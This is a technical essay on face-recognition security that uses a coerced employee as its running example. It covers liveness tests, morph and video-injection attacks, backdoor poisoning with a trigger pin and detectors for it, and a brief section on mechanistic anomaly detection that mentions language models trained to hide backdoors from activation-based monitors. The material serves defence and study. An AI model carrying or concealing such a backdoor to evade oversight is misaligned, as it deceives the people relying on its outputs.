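|---|---|---|---|
| One-class support vector machine | GoogLeNet | 35.9% | 10.5% |
| One-class support vector machine | VGGFace | 40.1% | 8.5% |
| Sparse reconstruction from training pictures | GoogLeNet | 37.9% | 9.4% |
| Sparse reconstruction from training pictures | VGGFace | 29.6% | 8.4% |
| Mahalanobis distance | GoogLeNet | 37.5% | 4.6% |
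| Mahalanobis distance | VGGFace | 28.6% | 12.9% |

The gain is large for every combination. A model of everyone has to accept all the ways people differ, and those differences can easily be larger than the difference between Alice and a picture of Alice. The system selects the model using the identity that the user has claimed or the recogniser has just supplied. Ivana Chingovska and André Anjos had already found in 2015 that client-specific models help when the detector also trains on attacks.

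Different people also had different ranges of scores, so Arashloo and Kittler tried a separate threshold for each person. This reduced the equal error rates on the test videos from 4.9–8.8 percent to 1.5–2.5 percent. The lower figures are optimistic, because finding the point where a person's two error rates are equal requires examples of attacks on that person. A company could still set Alice's threshold from her genuine logins alone by choosing her false-alarm rate in advance.

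These results are the best evidence so far for comparing Alice with her own past pictures rather than with everyone's. But they come from only 20 test subjects, and the anomalies all altered the surface of the whole face.

Baweja, Oza and colleagues (2020), in *Anomaly Detection-Based Unknown Face Presentation Attack Detection*, took the opposite approach to identity and tried to remove it. They retrained part of VGGFace together with a small classifier. Because they had no attacks to train on, they invented some in the form of random feature vectors drawn from a bell-shaped distribution around

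$$\mu^*=\alpha\mu_{\text{old}}+(1-\alpha)\mu_{\text{new}}$$

where $\mu_{\text{new}}$ is the mean feature vector of the current batch of genuine pictures, $\mu_{\text{old}}$ is that of the previous batch, and $\alpha$ is 0.8. The invented attacks therefore stay close to the genuine faces, as real ones tend to. A second term in the loss,

$$\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}\|\varphi(x_i)-\varphi(x_j)\|^2$$

pulls the feature vectors of all genuine faces together, whoever they show. Both ideas helped on Replay-Attack. The ACER was 20.7 percent with both, 32.9 percent without the second term, and 36.0 percent for an earlier method that placed the invented attacks around the origin.

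The researchers tested the method on four datasets, first on people absent from the training data and then on people whose genuine pictures the network had seen.

| Dataset | People | New people: best earlier method | New people: Baweja and colleagues | Same people: best earlier method | Same people: Baweja and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay-Attack | 50 | 30.1% | 20.7% | 10.0% | 7.3% |
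| Rose-Youtu | 20 | 35.8% | 31.6% | 17.5% | 10.4% |
| OULU-NPU | 55 | 45.2% | 30.2% | 13.9% | 12.5% |
| Spoof in the Wild | 165 | 37.0% | 23.3% | 23.4% | 21.6% |

The figures are ACERs at the threshold that minimises them, which an operator could not find without labelled attacks. Even at that threshold, the method misclassified between a fifth and a third of presentations by new people, averaged over the two kinds of error. On three of the datasets, training on genuine pictures of the same people more than halved the errors, although the network received no identity labels. Baweja and colleagues improved on earlier detectors that ignore identity, but their 7.3 percent error on Replay-Attack is higher than the 4.6 percent of the simpler client-specific detector from 2018. This comparison is rough because the two tests used different protocols.

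### Comparing a suspect picture with a trusted one

Detectors can also use identity by comparing two pictures directly. In *Differential Anomaly Detection for Facial Images*, Ibsen, Gonzalez-Soler and colleagues (2021) passed a suspect picture and a trusted one through ArcFace, a face recognition network, and subtracted one feature vector from the other. A one-class detector learned from genuine pairs how two pictures of the same person normally differ, for instance because of age, light or pose, and flagged differences that did not fit this pattern.

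Their best set-up had these equal error rates:

| Anomaly | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| Silicone masks | 0% |
| Face swaps | 0–0.7% |
| Make-up imitating another person | 3.6% |
| Morphs | 2.2–5.6% |
| Retouched portraits | 17.7–24.5% |

The mean over 13 tests was 4.23 percent, and retouching accounts for more than three quarters of it. The tests of physical attacks used few images, so Ibsen and colleagues advise caution about those results. They also did not consider an attacker who knows how the detector works.

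Retouching is the most relevant case for Alice. The software slimmed noses and enlarged mouths a little, but the picture still showed the same person. Widened eyes are a change of roughly that size, and a detector built on identity features may have similar trouble with them.

Ibsen and colleagues did not expect their method to detect printed photographs or replayed videos, since these leave the face unchanged and an identity network is unlikely to record the difference. Yet Arashloo and Kittler detected such attacks with features from VGGFace, also an identity network. Ibsen and colleagues used ArcFace, partly because its features vary little between images of the same person. The older VGGFace features may retain more detail of the picture's surface, which could explain the different result. Whether features can be reused for another check therefore depends on the recogniser, so a company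 would have to test its own.

### Government tests of liveness detection

Ngan and colleagues tested 82 algorithms on about 21,000 genuine pictures and 20,000 attacks of nine kinds. They named only the kinds that several developers could already detect well, to avoid encouraging developers to tune their algorithms to the rest. The best algorithm for each kind of impersonation attack in still pictures achieved the following results at a BPCER of 1 percent.

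| Attack | Pictures | Share missed (APCER) |
|---|---|---|
| Printed photograph or screen | 1,417 | 0% |
| The same, zoomed in to hide edges and hands | 1,417 | 0.5% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 207 | 0% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 4,573 | 1.2% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 1,119 | 7% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 619 | 13% |

The best algorithm varied by row, and Ngan writes that none detected every attack. Adding the scores of four good algorithms worked better than using the best single one on every kind of impersonation. Zooming in increased the errors of all the algorithms, some by a lot, which suggests that they had partly learned to detect the tablet's frame or the fingers holding it. With zero misses among 207 mask pictures, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 1.4 percent, even if the pictures were independent.

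The genuine pictures all showed a cooperative person with a neutral expression, so the test did not measure the false-alarm rate for people who are frightened, laughing or out of breath. It therefore doesn't show whether a liveness check would flag Alice's terrified face more often than her calm one.

NIST's test covered passive detection, which analyses a picture without asking the user to do anything. Slides from the biometrics research centre CITeR (2025) list two alternatives from the ISO/IEC standard. A system can provoke an involuntary response, for example by shining random colours of light, or it can request a voluntary one, such as blinking or smiling at a particular moment. Many vendors call systems that make such requests "active".

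Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* describes a US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) test of 21 active and passive systems, with 660 volunteers and more than 1,200 attacks. Two active and two passive systems stopped every attack, while one system missed 88 percent of the attacks that used screens or printouts. The active systems rejected genuine users more often. The median active system accepted them 85 percent of the time, and error rates were 9 percent for people aged 18 to 45 but 20 percent for older people.

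In DHS's follow-up, reported in 2026, all 12 passive systems were fast enough, but only one met the required APCER, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. That system, from Paravision, missed 1.7 percent of attacks, flagged fewer than 0.5 percent of genuine users and took 2.3 seconds. An active system from Idemia missed 3.3 percent of attacks, flagged 4.8 percent of genuine users and took 23 seconds. Another active system missed no attacks but flagged about 6 percent of genuine users.

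These error rates are much lower than those the one-class studies reported for new people. They don't show whether to train on attacks, because the published results don't group the systems by training method.

### Detecting morphs

Morph detection provides clearer evidence about that choice. A single-image detector examines only the suspect photograph, usually for traces of editing such as odd skin texture or smears around the iris. A differential detector also uses a second photograph known to be genuine, such as one taken at a border gate.

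In 2025, NIST reported that the best single-image detectors caught up to 100 percent of morphs at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent if they had trained on examples from the same morphing software. On morphs from unfamiliar software, the detection rate could fall well below 40 percent. The best differential detectors caught between 72 and 90 percent across different kinds of software. Ngan and Grother attribute this consistency to the fact that these detectors use identity information instead of the traces left by a particular program. Those traces are also easy to remove by touching up the morph or by printing and rescanning it.

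So detectors trained on known attacks work very well until the attacker changes tools. Detectors that use information about who the person should be are somewhat less accurate on familiar morphs but do better on new ones. The client-specific detectors showed a similar pattern.

NIST is still cautious about these systems. Biometric Update reported that in 2026 Ngan gave the example of a leading differential detector that catches about 72 percent of morphs at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Ngan suggested running such detectors in the background and investigating flagged cases later. NIST considers prevention more effective than detection. If Alice's employer lets staff email their own enrolment photographs, she could send a morph of herself and a friend, and the door would open for both. Taking the photograph at the office prevents this.

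### Injected and AI-generated video

None of NIST's 2023 results apply to injected video, which the test excluded. Ngan and colleagues note that injection is a particular concern on personal devices, where software may not be able to tell a virtual camera from a physical one. A camera wired into the wall beside a door is harder to replace, so Alice's employer should worry more about injection when staff log in from home.

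In 2026, Jake Moore, an adviser at the security company ESET, showed that the attack works outside the laboratory. He made a false identity document with an image tool and injected an AI-generated video to pass a bank's liveness check. He opened an account, closed it at once and told the bank. Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity pro demonstrates IAD importance for facial recognition at RSAC 2026* (2026) also reports his view that requests to blink or turn the head no longer offer meaningful protection. His success shows that widely available tools can defeat a current commercial check, but one attempt can't establish how often such attacks succeed.

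Standard tests for injection are recent. SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026) states that the European specification CEN/TS 18099 covers injected data and leaves presentation attacks to the ISO/IEC 30107 standards. A certificate for detecting one kind of attack is therefore no evidence that a system detects the other. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) reports that the testing laboratory iBeta began offering tests against the European specification in 2026 and that an ISO/IEC standard should follow in 2027.

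iProov's *Injection Attack Resilience in Liveness* claims that its product blocked every injection attempt in 40 days of independent testing and wrongly rejected 1.3 percent of genuine users. This is the company's own summary, and the result covers only the attack methods the testers tried. Detectors that examine only the picture will need frequent retesting because video generators keep improving. Moore recommends combining the face with evidence that doesn't depend on how the video looks, such as the user's location or a cryptographic key stored on her device.

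### Alice passes every check

A coerced Alice is live and genuine, so she passes the liveness check and the other checks. Her enrolment picture is not a morph, and the video comes straight from the door camera. If the system asks her to blink or turn her head, she can, and the man with the knife will presumably force her to. A differential detector compares her with a trusted picture of herself and finds a match.

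Passing these checks therefore provides no evidence that Alice is acting freely. Suppose 10,000 logins include 9,989 ordinary ones, 10 made with photographs and 1 made under duress. A perfect liveness detector rejects the 10 photographs and accepts the rest, so there is still one coerced login for every 9,989 ordinary ones. Better liveness detection could even make coercion more attractive, because an attacker who can no longer use Alice's photograph may force her to log in instead.

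## Poisoned examples hidden inside a class

An attacker can also tamper with a face recogniser before anyone installs it. In a backdoor attack, he plants behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off later. Suppose Mallory adds pictures of himself wearing a yellow pin to the training data and labels them "Alice". The trained network then identifies him as Alice when he wears the pin. It still identifies Alice correctly, and Mallory too when he isn't wearing the pin, so ordinary accuracy tests don't detect the attack.

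Mallory's pictures are anomalous members of the class "Alice" if the class includes every picture labeled "Alice". The genuine pictures have that label because of Alice's face, while the poisoned ones have it because of the pin. The reference set is the other pictures with the same label, and the purpose is to find which pictures to delete.

This search has an advantage over the search for fear because the network can fit Mallory's false labels only by responding to the pin, whereas training does not reward a recogniser for preserving Alice's expression. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, argue that training therefore amplifies the trigger in the feature vectors. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, add that a poisoned picture still resembles its source class, here Mallory,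 which the network has to keep apart from Alice. Detection still requires the poisoned and clean pictures to remain separate in the features, so complete neural collapse would hide the poison too.

### Activation clustering

The method of Chen and colleagues has five steps:

1. Train the network on the untrusted data.
2. Pass every training example through it and record the output of the last hidden layer.
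3. Sort these feature vectors by label.
4. Reduce each vector to 10 numbers with independent component analysis, which re-describes the data as a mixture of statistically independent sources.
5. Divide each label's vectors into two clusters with k-means, which assigns each vector to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the mean of its cluster, and repeats.

K-means splits a class into two clusters whether or not it contains poison. In a clean class, they might be Alice with and without glasses. The most reliable of three tests for telling the cases apart is to retrain the network without the suspect cluster and use it to classify the excluded pictures. Let $l$ be the number that get their original label and $p$ the number that get the most common other label. A ratio $l/p$ below 1 indicates poison. If the new network labels 36 of 40 excluded pictures "Mallory" and 2 "Alice", the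 ratio is 0.06. If the excluded pictures show Alice in glasses, the network should label most of them "Alice". Across ten classes that Chen and colleagues tested, the ratio was at most 0.13 with poison and at least 3.54 without.

Comparing cluster sizes takes less computation because it needs no retraining. Clean classes split between 50–50 and 70–30, while a class with 15 percent poison usually split 85–15. The third test, the silhouette score, measures how well two clusters fit the data, but some poisoned classes scored no higher than clean ones.

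When 10 percent of a set of handwritten digits was poisoned, the clustering sorted 99.97 percent of the images correctly, compared with 58.6 percent when it used raw pixels. It made no errors on stop signs that had a sticker and were labelled "speed limit", or on positive film reviews that ended in a made-up word and were labelled "negative". It also worked when Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class. The network had not been trained to tell those digits apart, so the clearest division was still between poisoned and clean images. If the same is true of faces, clustering would find Mallory's pin despite Alice's glasses.

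### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues look for a single direction in which the poison stands out. For the $n$ examples with a given label, they subtract the mean feature vector $\bar\varphi$ from each feature vector and stack the results as the rows of a matrix:

$$M=\begin{bmatrix}\varphi(x_1)-\bar\varphi\\ \vdots\\ \varphi(x_n)-\bar\varphi\end{bmatrix}$$

The top right singular vector $v$ of this matrix is the direction, of length one, along which the examples vary most. Each example's score is its squared projection onto that direction:

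$$\tau_i=\big((\varphi(x_i)-\bar\varphi)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The defender estimates the largest number of poisoned examples a class could contain, removes 1.5 times that many of the highest-scoring examples from every class, and retrains the network.

Suppose the label "Alice" has eight clean pictures and two poisoned ones. The first feature varies with head angle, and the second responds to the pin. The pictures come in pairs that differ only in the sign of the first feature.

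| Pictures | Features | Score | Score if the pin's effect is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two clean | (±3, 0) | 1 | 9 |
| Two clean | (±2, 1) | 0 | 4 |
| Two clean | (±2, −1) | 4 | 4 |
| Two clean | (±1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Two poisoned | (±1, 5) | 16 | 1 |

The mean of all ten pictures is (0, 1). The features are uncorrelated, with a variance of 3.8 along the first and 4.4 along the second, so $v$ is (0, 1). Each picture's score is therefore the squared difference between its second feature and 1. The defender removes both poisoned pictures and one innocent picture with a score of 4.

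In the last column, the poisoned pictures have a second feature of 4 instead of 5. The variance along that feature falls to 2.96, so $v$ switches to the angle of the head. The poisoned pictures now get the lowest score, so the defender deletes three pictures of Alice. K-means fails at the same point, because dividing the pictures by head angle gives tighter clusters than separating the poison.

Tran and colleagues prove a condition under which the method works. Let the clean examples have mean $\mu_D$ and the poisoned ones mean $\mu_W$, let the poison make up a share $\varepsilon$ of the class, below one half, and let neither group have a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction. If

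$$\|\mu_D-\mu_W\|^2\ \ge\ \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

then some threshold on the projection has fewer than a share $\varepsilon$ of the clean examples above it and fewer than a share $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned ones below it. The reason is that mixing the groups adds a variance of $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\|\mu_D-\mu_W\|^2$ along the line between their means. When this is large enough, $v$ points roughly along that line.

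The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the example, it would require a gap of 11.6 between the means, though a gap of 5 was enough. The required gap grows as the poison gets rarer. With $\sigma=1$, it is 7.7 for 10 percent poison and 24.5 for 1 percent. One unreported coerced login among 250 would have to lie 38.7 standard deviations from Alice's usual pictures for the guarantee to cover it.

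In tests on CIFAR-10, the attacks added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000. In most cases the method removed all or nearly all of them, and the retrained network was about as likely to misclassify an image with the trigger as a network trained only on clean images. In the worst case in the main experiments, 57 poisoned images remained, which were too few to keep the backdoor working. The method also worked when cats and dogs were combined into a single class.

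A NeurIPS 2018 reviewer of *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* objected that the experiments did not test whether harmless outliers would mislead the algorithm. This matters for faces because the method also deletes pictures from clean classes. When set to allow for 250 poisoned images, it removes 375 from every class of 5,000, and it might remove the rare pictures of Alice in which she looks upset. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10 hardly changed, but that does not show whether the network became worse at recognising unusual pictures.

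### Backdoors in face recognisers

Both methods need the full training data, including the poisoned examples, which a company that buys a finished recogniser rarely has. Unnervik and Marcel (2022), in *An anomaly detection approach for backdoored neural networks*, therefore look for anomalous networks instead of anomalous pictures. Their defender has the clean part of the training data and uses it to train a reference set of clean networks.

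Researchers fine-tuned 30 clean and 22 backdoored copies of FaceNet, a face recognition network, on pictures of 10,575 people. Each backdoor let one randomly chosen person pass as another with a trigger such as a flower or a checkerboard. The detector compresses the weight vectors of a network's last linear layer and fits a mixture of bell curves to the compressed vectors from 18 clean networks. It multiplies the probabilities of all the vectors in a new network under this mixture, and a low product indicates a backdoor. The detector had an AUROC of 1.0 on the other 12 clean networks and the 22 backdoored ones.

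That result came from favourable conditions. All the networks started from the same weights, and fine-tuning changed only the last layers, including the one the detector inspected. In a doctoral thesis, *Performing And Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Algorithms*, Unnervik (2024) repeated the test with a different loss and also fine-tuned the last convolutional layer. The new test used 193 clean networks, 135 of them to fit the detector, and 18 backdoored networks that had learned their backdoors well enough. The AUROC ranged from 0.45 to 0.78, depending on the layer. Unnervik suspects that the traces of a backdoor spread out as training changes more layers.

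The thesis then turns to single inputs, with a method that also appears in Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues (2024), in *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection*. The door runs two recognisers from different suppliers on every picture. Their feature vectors $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ are not directly comparable, so a linear layer with weights $A$ and offset $b$ learns to translate one into the other from unlabelled faces. The anomaly score measures their disagreement:

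$$s(x)=1-\cos\big(A\varphi_1(x)+b,\ \varphi_2(x)\big)$$

If only one network has the backdoor, it represents Mallory with his pin as Alice while the other represents him as Mallory, and the score is high. The method still works if both networks have backdoors, as long as the backdoors differ. The table gives results for ten combinations of networks and triggers. Its last column shows how often the same triggers raised an alarm in pairs of clean networks, where they were harmless.

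| False-alarm rate on ordinary faces | Poisoned inputs missed, average | Missed, worst case | False alarms on harmless patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 58.6% | 91.3% | 0% |
| 1% | 22.1% | 49.3% | 0–4.2% |
| 5% | 4.0% | 12.8% | 13–31% |

A 5 percent false-alarm rate produces many false alarms at a busy entrance, and at 1 percent the pair misses more than a fifth of the attacks. But model pairing needs neither the training data nor access to the networks' weights, which makes it the most practical of these methods for a company that buys its recogniser. It can't detect that Alice is being coerced, because both networks recognise her and their outputs agree.

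Parts of the system other than the recogniser can also have backdoors. *Survivability of Backdoor Attacks on Unconstrained Face Recognition Systems* (Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated backdoors in the face detector, including one that shifts the facial landmarks the system relies on. If two recognisers share a tampered detector, they receive the same bad crop and might well agree on a wrong answer.

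### Which assumptions fail

Researchers still use both methods from 2018, often as baselines, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adapts the spectral method to models of program code. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*, Tamang (2026) used small chest X-rays and CIFAR-10 and found that the success of both methods depends heavily on the set-up. The percentages in the first column are shares of the whole training set, whereas Tran and colleagues gave theirs as shares of one class.

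| Poison in the training set | X-rays: spectral AUROC | X-rays: clustering detection rate | CIFAR-10: spectral AUROC | CIFAR-10: clustering detection rate | Poison in CIFAR-10 target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 99.6% | 0.93 | 91.6% | 9% |
| 5% | 0.94 | 99.8% | 0.81 | 96.0% | 33% |
| 10% | 0.89 | 99.5% | 0.55 | 0% | 50% |

In the last row, the backdoor worked 97.2 percent of the time, yet clustering flagged none of the 50,000 training images. Tamang's version flags the smaller cluster only if it holds at most 35 percent of the class, and here the poison made up half. The spectral score probably fails because the mean of two equal groups lies halfway between them, so clean and poisoned images get similar squared projections. Combining the two scores helped on the X-rays but couldn't help here. However, the poison had increased the target class to 10,000 images, more than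 twice the average of the other classes, which makes the poisoning conspicuous.

Other assumptions are harder to check by counting. According to *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), methods that inspect activations work when the poisoned pictures form a coherent group, but can fail when the trigger varies from picture to picture or its influence is spread over many neurons. *RPP* (2026), which proposes a detector with a mathematical guarantee, criticises existing defences for assuming that every class has about the same number of examples. A company's records break this assumption when a new employee has far fewer examples than everyone else. In a clean-label attack, every poisoned picture keeps its correct label, so reclassifying the excluded pictures can't reveal a false label.

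Published success rates are weak evidence of how well defences handle such cases. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73 percent tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Few considered clean-label attacks, and hardly any considered an attacker who knows the defence. The team also ran more than 3,000 experiments, in which the defences' effectiveness varied substantially with the set-up. Some defences did much worse on harder datasets and against stealthier attacks than their original papers had reported.

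### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Chen and colleagues built their method on the observation that a network can give two inputs the same label for different reasons. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2022, applies this idea to any behaviour of a network. A detector learns how the network normally produces its outputs from trusted inputs, then flags an input that gets a usual output for an unusual internal reason. Mallory with his pin fits this description, but a coerced Alice doesn't, because the recogniser identifies her by her face as it does every morning. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) explains that, unlike backdoor detection, the approach doesn't assume a particular cause for the anomaly, such as a rare codeword. The paper tested many detectors on language models trained to behave differently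 in certain contexts. Some worked well on some tasks, but none worked on every model and task. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports better results on language models with backdoors. Once a model had thoroughly learned a simple trigger, both the new method and detectors based on activations had AUROCs above 0.94. On a model trained to hide its backdoor from activation-based detectors, the new method, which doesn't rely on activation patterns, detected every triggered input without error.

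## False alarms, duress codes and the response to an alarm

Coerced logins are so rare that even an accurate detector would raise far more false alarms than true ones. Suppose a company records 1,000,000 logins, 10 of them under duress, and its detector flags 90 percent of coerced logins and 1 percent of all others. It would catch 9 of the 10 coerced logins but also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,100 would be true.

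With a base rate of $\pi$, a detection rate of $d$ and a false-alarm rate of $f$, the share of alarms that are true is

$$P(\text{coerced}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{d\pi}{d\pi+f(1-\pi)}$$

A better detection rate hardly helps, because catching all 10 instead of 9 would add only one true alarm to the 10,000 false ones. For half the alarms to be true, the system could raise only 9 false ones, a false-alarm rate of about 9 in a million. The experiments on skin conductance had false-alarm rates of about 2 percent, more than 2,000 times higher.

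*The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument about software that monitors computer systems for break-ins, and concludes that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in its performance. One of the paper's examples is a medical test that is 99 percent accurate, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1 percent chance of being ill, because healthy people are so common that those who test positive by mistake far outnumber the sick.

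A company could at least measure a false-alarm rate this low. If a detector raises no alarms in $n$ independent normal logins, its false-alarm rate is below about $3/n$ with 95 percent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 9 in a million would therefore take about 333,000 normal logins without a false alarm.

An estimate of ten coerced logins in a million may also be too high. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), in its *Report on Emergency Technology for Use with ATMs* (2010), cites older bank surveys that put crime at cash machines at between one case per 1 million and one per 3.5 million transactions. Those figures include crimes other than robbery. At one case per 3.5 million, the same detector would raise about 39,000 false alarms for every true one.

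### What a second signal adds

In terms of odds, the formula becomes a multiplication:

$$\frac{P(\text{coerced}\mid\text{alarm})}{P(\text{normal}\mid\text{alarm})}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{d}{f}$$

Before the alarm, the odds that a login is coerced are about 1 to 100,000. The alarm multiplies them by 0.9/0.01, or 90. To reach even odds, the evidence has to multiply them by 100,000.

Context can identify logins with a higher base rate of coercion. Suppose 10,000 of the logins happen at night, including 5 of the 10 coerced ones. The base rate at night is then 1 in 2,000, and the detector averages 4.5 true alarms and 100 false ones on those logins. But a company that runs the detector only at night misses the other five coerced logins.

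If a second detector has the same error rates as the first and makes errors independently of it, an alarm from both multiplies the odds by 90 × 90, or 8,100. On average, 8.1 true alarms and 100 false ones remain.

The gain is much smaller if the two detectors make the same mistakes. Suppose one measures sweat and the other heart rate, and running for the bus raises both. If the second raises a false alarm in half the cases where the first does, the pair multiplies the odds by

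$$\frac{d_1}{f_1}\times\frac{P(\text{alarm}_2\mid\text{alarm}_1,\text{coerced})}{P(\text{alarm}_2\mid\text{alarm}_1,\text{normal})}=90\times\frac{0.9}{0.5}=162$$

The second detector contributes a factor of 1.8 instead of 90, and 5,000 false alarms remain.

The table compares several set-ups over the same million logins. In the third row, the second signal is a person standing very close, which I assume happens in 80 percent of coerced logins and 5 percent of normal ones.

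| Set-up | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| One detector, at night only | 4.5 | 100 | 4.3% |
| Detector and a person standing close | 7.2 | 500 | 1.4% |
| Sweat and heart rate, with shared errors | 8.1 | 5,000 | 0.16% |
| Two independent detectors | 8.1 | 100 | 7.5% |
| Three independent detectors | 7.3 | 1 | 88% |

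Three independent detectors would be enough, but it's hard to think of three. A frightened face, sweat and a fast heartbeat share many innocent causes. Signals of different kinds, such as a face, the position of a second person and a code typed on a keypad, are more likely to fail for different reasons.

The second signal can also come later. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is costly when intruders are rare, while ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" as a compromise. A door has to open within seconds, but a guard could still wait to see whether Alice goes to her desk or to a storeroom she never uses.

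### Fraud alarms at banks

South Korean banks run detectors on a very large scale for a related problem, voice phishing, in which callers pose as prosecutors, police or bank employees and talk people into transferring money. Like Alice, each victim is the right person using her own account for someone else's benefit, although she has been deceived rather than held at knifepoint.

In 2025, the fraud detection systems of five major banks flagged 1.11 million suspicious transactions, according to The Korea Times' *Voice phishing cases detected by major banks double in 2025* (2026). The banks took temporary measures against 157,000 of these and later confirmed 8,760 as fraud. About 0.8 percent of the flags and 5.6 percent of the interventions led to a confirmed case, compared with 0.5 and 3.5 percent in 2024. The detection rate cannot be calculated from these figures because they exclude fraud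 that the systems missed.

Most of the flags were apparently false alarms, yet the banks keep the systems running. They can do so because most flags lead to no intervention, and an intervention usually causes the customer some delay and annoyance.

Some of the signals come from cameras. In 2022, Shinhan Bank introduced cash machines that check for behaviour common in its voice phishing data, such as talking on the phone or wearing sunglasses and a hat, as Yu reported in *Shinhan Bank Introduces Financial Sector's First 'AI Anomaly Detection ATM'*. The bank had extended them to all its branches by July 2025, according to *은행이 이동통신 전시회 찾는 까닭…보이스피싱 잡는 데 AI 쓰인다* (2026) in the newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun.

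Lee explains in *Shinhan Bank "AI Detects Suspicious Behavior at ATMs Nationwide"* that the machines respond in two stages. Unusual behaviour alone only brings up a warning on the screen. If the transaction also looks suspicious, the bank asks for further proof of identity and may block the transaction. The warning is a good use of a weak signal, because many people wear hats and a wrongly flagged customer loses only a few seconds reading it.

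After the first machines went into branches with many elderly customers, accounts reported for fraud fell by 67 percent and fraud cases by 38 percent. These are the bank's own figures, with no comparison group. Fraud might have fallen anyway, or the callers might have sent their victims to other machines.

Banks have also begun to use signals from outside the bank. In October 2026, the mobile carrier LG Uplus and Woori Bank started a service that links phone calls to bank transfers (*LG Uplus, Woori Bank team up to spot voice phishing calls*, The Korea Times, 2026). A call app warns the bank when a customer has talked to a suspected phishing number or heard an AI-altered voice, and the bank then monitors that customer's transactions more closely. A suspicious call and an odd transfer have fairly different innocent causes, so the two together should be much stronger evidence of fraud than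 either alone.

Shinhan's bank, card, securities and insurance companies share alerts with one another. Over about four months they analysed 2,836 alerts from sister companies and found 182 abnormal transactions, or 6.4 percent, according to Money Today's *Shinhan Financial Group Protects Over 3.4 Billion Won* (2026). The 3.4 billion won in the headline includes account balances that the criminals had not necessarily tried to take.

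Osaka has changed the behaviour of innocent customers instead. The Star's *No phones at ATM for seniors* (2025) reports that, since August 2025, an ordinance has prohibited people aged 65 and over from talking on the phone while using a cash machine, though it carries no penalty. The ordinance also urges businesses to work towards machines that detect such calls with AI. If most people obey the rule, a call becomes much stronger evidence of fraud. Similarly, an employer could have staff enter one at a time, so that two people entering together would be stronger evidence of duress.

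### What to do about an alarm

A bank can tolerate false alarms because responding to them costs little. The response at Alice's door must also be safe for her if someone is holding a knife to her back. The table lists the main options.

| Response | Coerced person | Wrongly flagged person | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse access | The attacker may blame her and hurt her | Can't get in, and may have to explain why she looked upset | Protects its property, loses working time |
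| Delay | Spends longer with the attacker, but a deceived person gets time to think | Waits | Pays little, apart from complaints |
| Silent alarm | Gets help if it comes in time and doesn't start a fight | May meet guards or armed police | Pays for every false call-out |
| Appear to comply, with limited access | The attacker may leave satisfied, unless he notices | Finds that something doesn't work and can't tell why | Has to build a convincing limit, and loses whatever it still allows |

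The employer's interests can conflict with Alice's when a system refuses access under duress. Matthew and Anderson recommend refusal for bank vaults and tills. Like the cryptographic keys that fail under stress, it might deter robbers who know about the system. But a robber who doesn't know about it will be next to the employee when she is refused, and may hurt her. Wells Fargo told the FTC that customers are safest if they comply during a robbery.

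Delay works well when the criminal is on the phone. KakaoBank's AI system calls customers about suspicious transfers and asks them to stop and check. In its first month it covered about 100,000 transfers, and the share that customers cancelled was 54 percent higher than before, according to 전's report for the Korean news service Newspim, *카카오뱅크, AI 콜봇으로 금융사기 거래 차단*. The report doesn't give the share itself, so the number of frauds this stopped is unknown. If a man with a knife were standing next to Alice, he would hear the call too and could tell her what to answer.

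The same goes for further identity checks. The Asia Business Daily's *Shinhan Bank Introduces 'Voice Phishing Monitoring Video Verification'* describes how bank staff video-call a customer after an alarm and compare her with the information on file. Alice would pass this check, though an attentive employee might notice that something was wrong.

The usefulness of a silent alarm depends on the response it brings. According to US figures for 2006 cited by the FTC, police arrived within five minutes in 26 percent of reported robberies and in six to ten minutes in another 39 percent. A guard in the same building could arrive sooner.

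Limits that apply to everyone need no detector. Losses from one kind of cash-machine scam in Japan fell markedly in the first half of 2018 after banks lowered the maximum transfer, according to The Japan Times (2018). A company could similarly require two employees in different places to approve opening a vault, so that threatening Alice alone would not be enough to open it.

How drastic a response can be depends on how likely the alarm is to be true. If $p$ is that probability, $b$ the benefit of responding to a true alarm and $c$ the cost of responding to a false one, then responding is worthwhile when

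$$p\,b>(1-p)\,c$$

If only about one alarm in 1,100 is true, the benefit of responding to a true alarm must be at least 1,100 times the cost of each response. Sending the police every time would fail this test, and they would soon stop coming. Having a guard look at the live picture for 30 seconds might pass, because checking 10,000 false alarms would take about 83 hours over the million logins.

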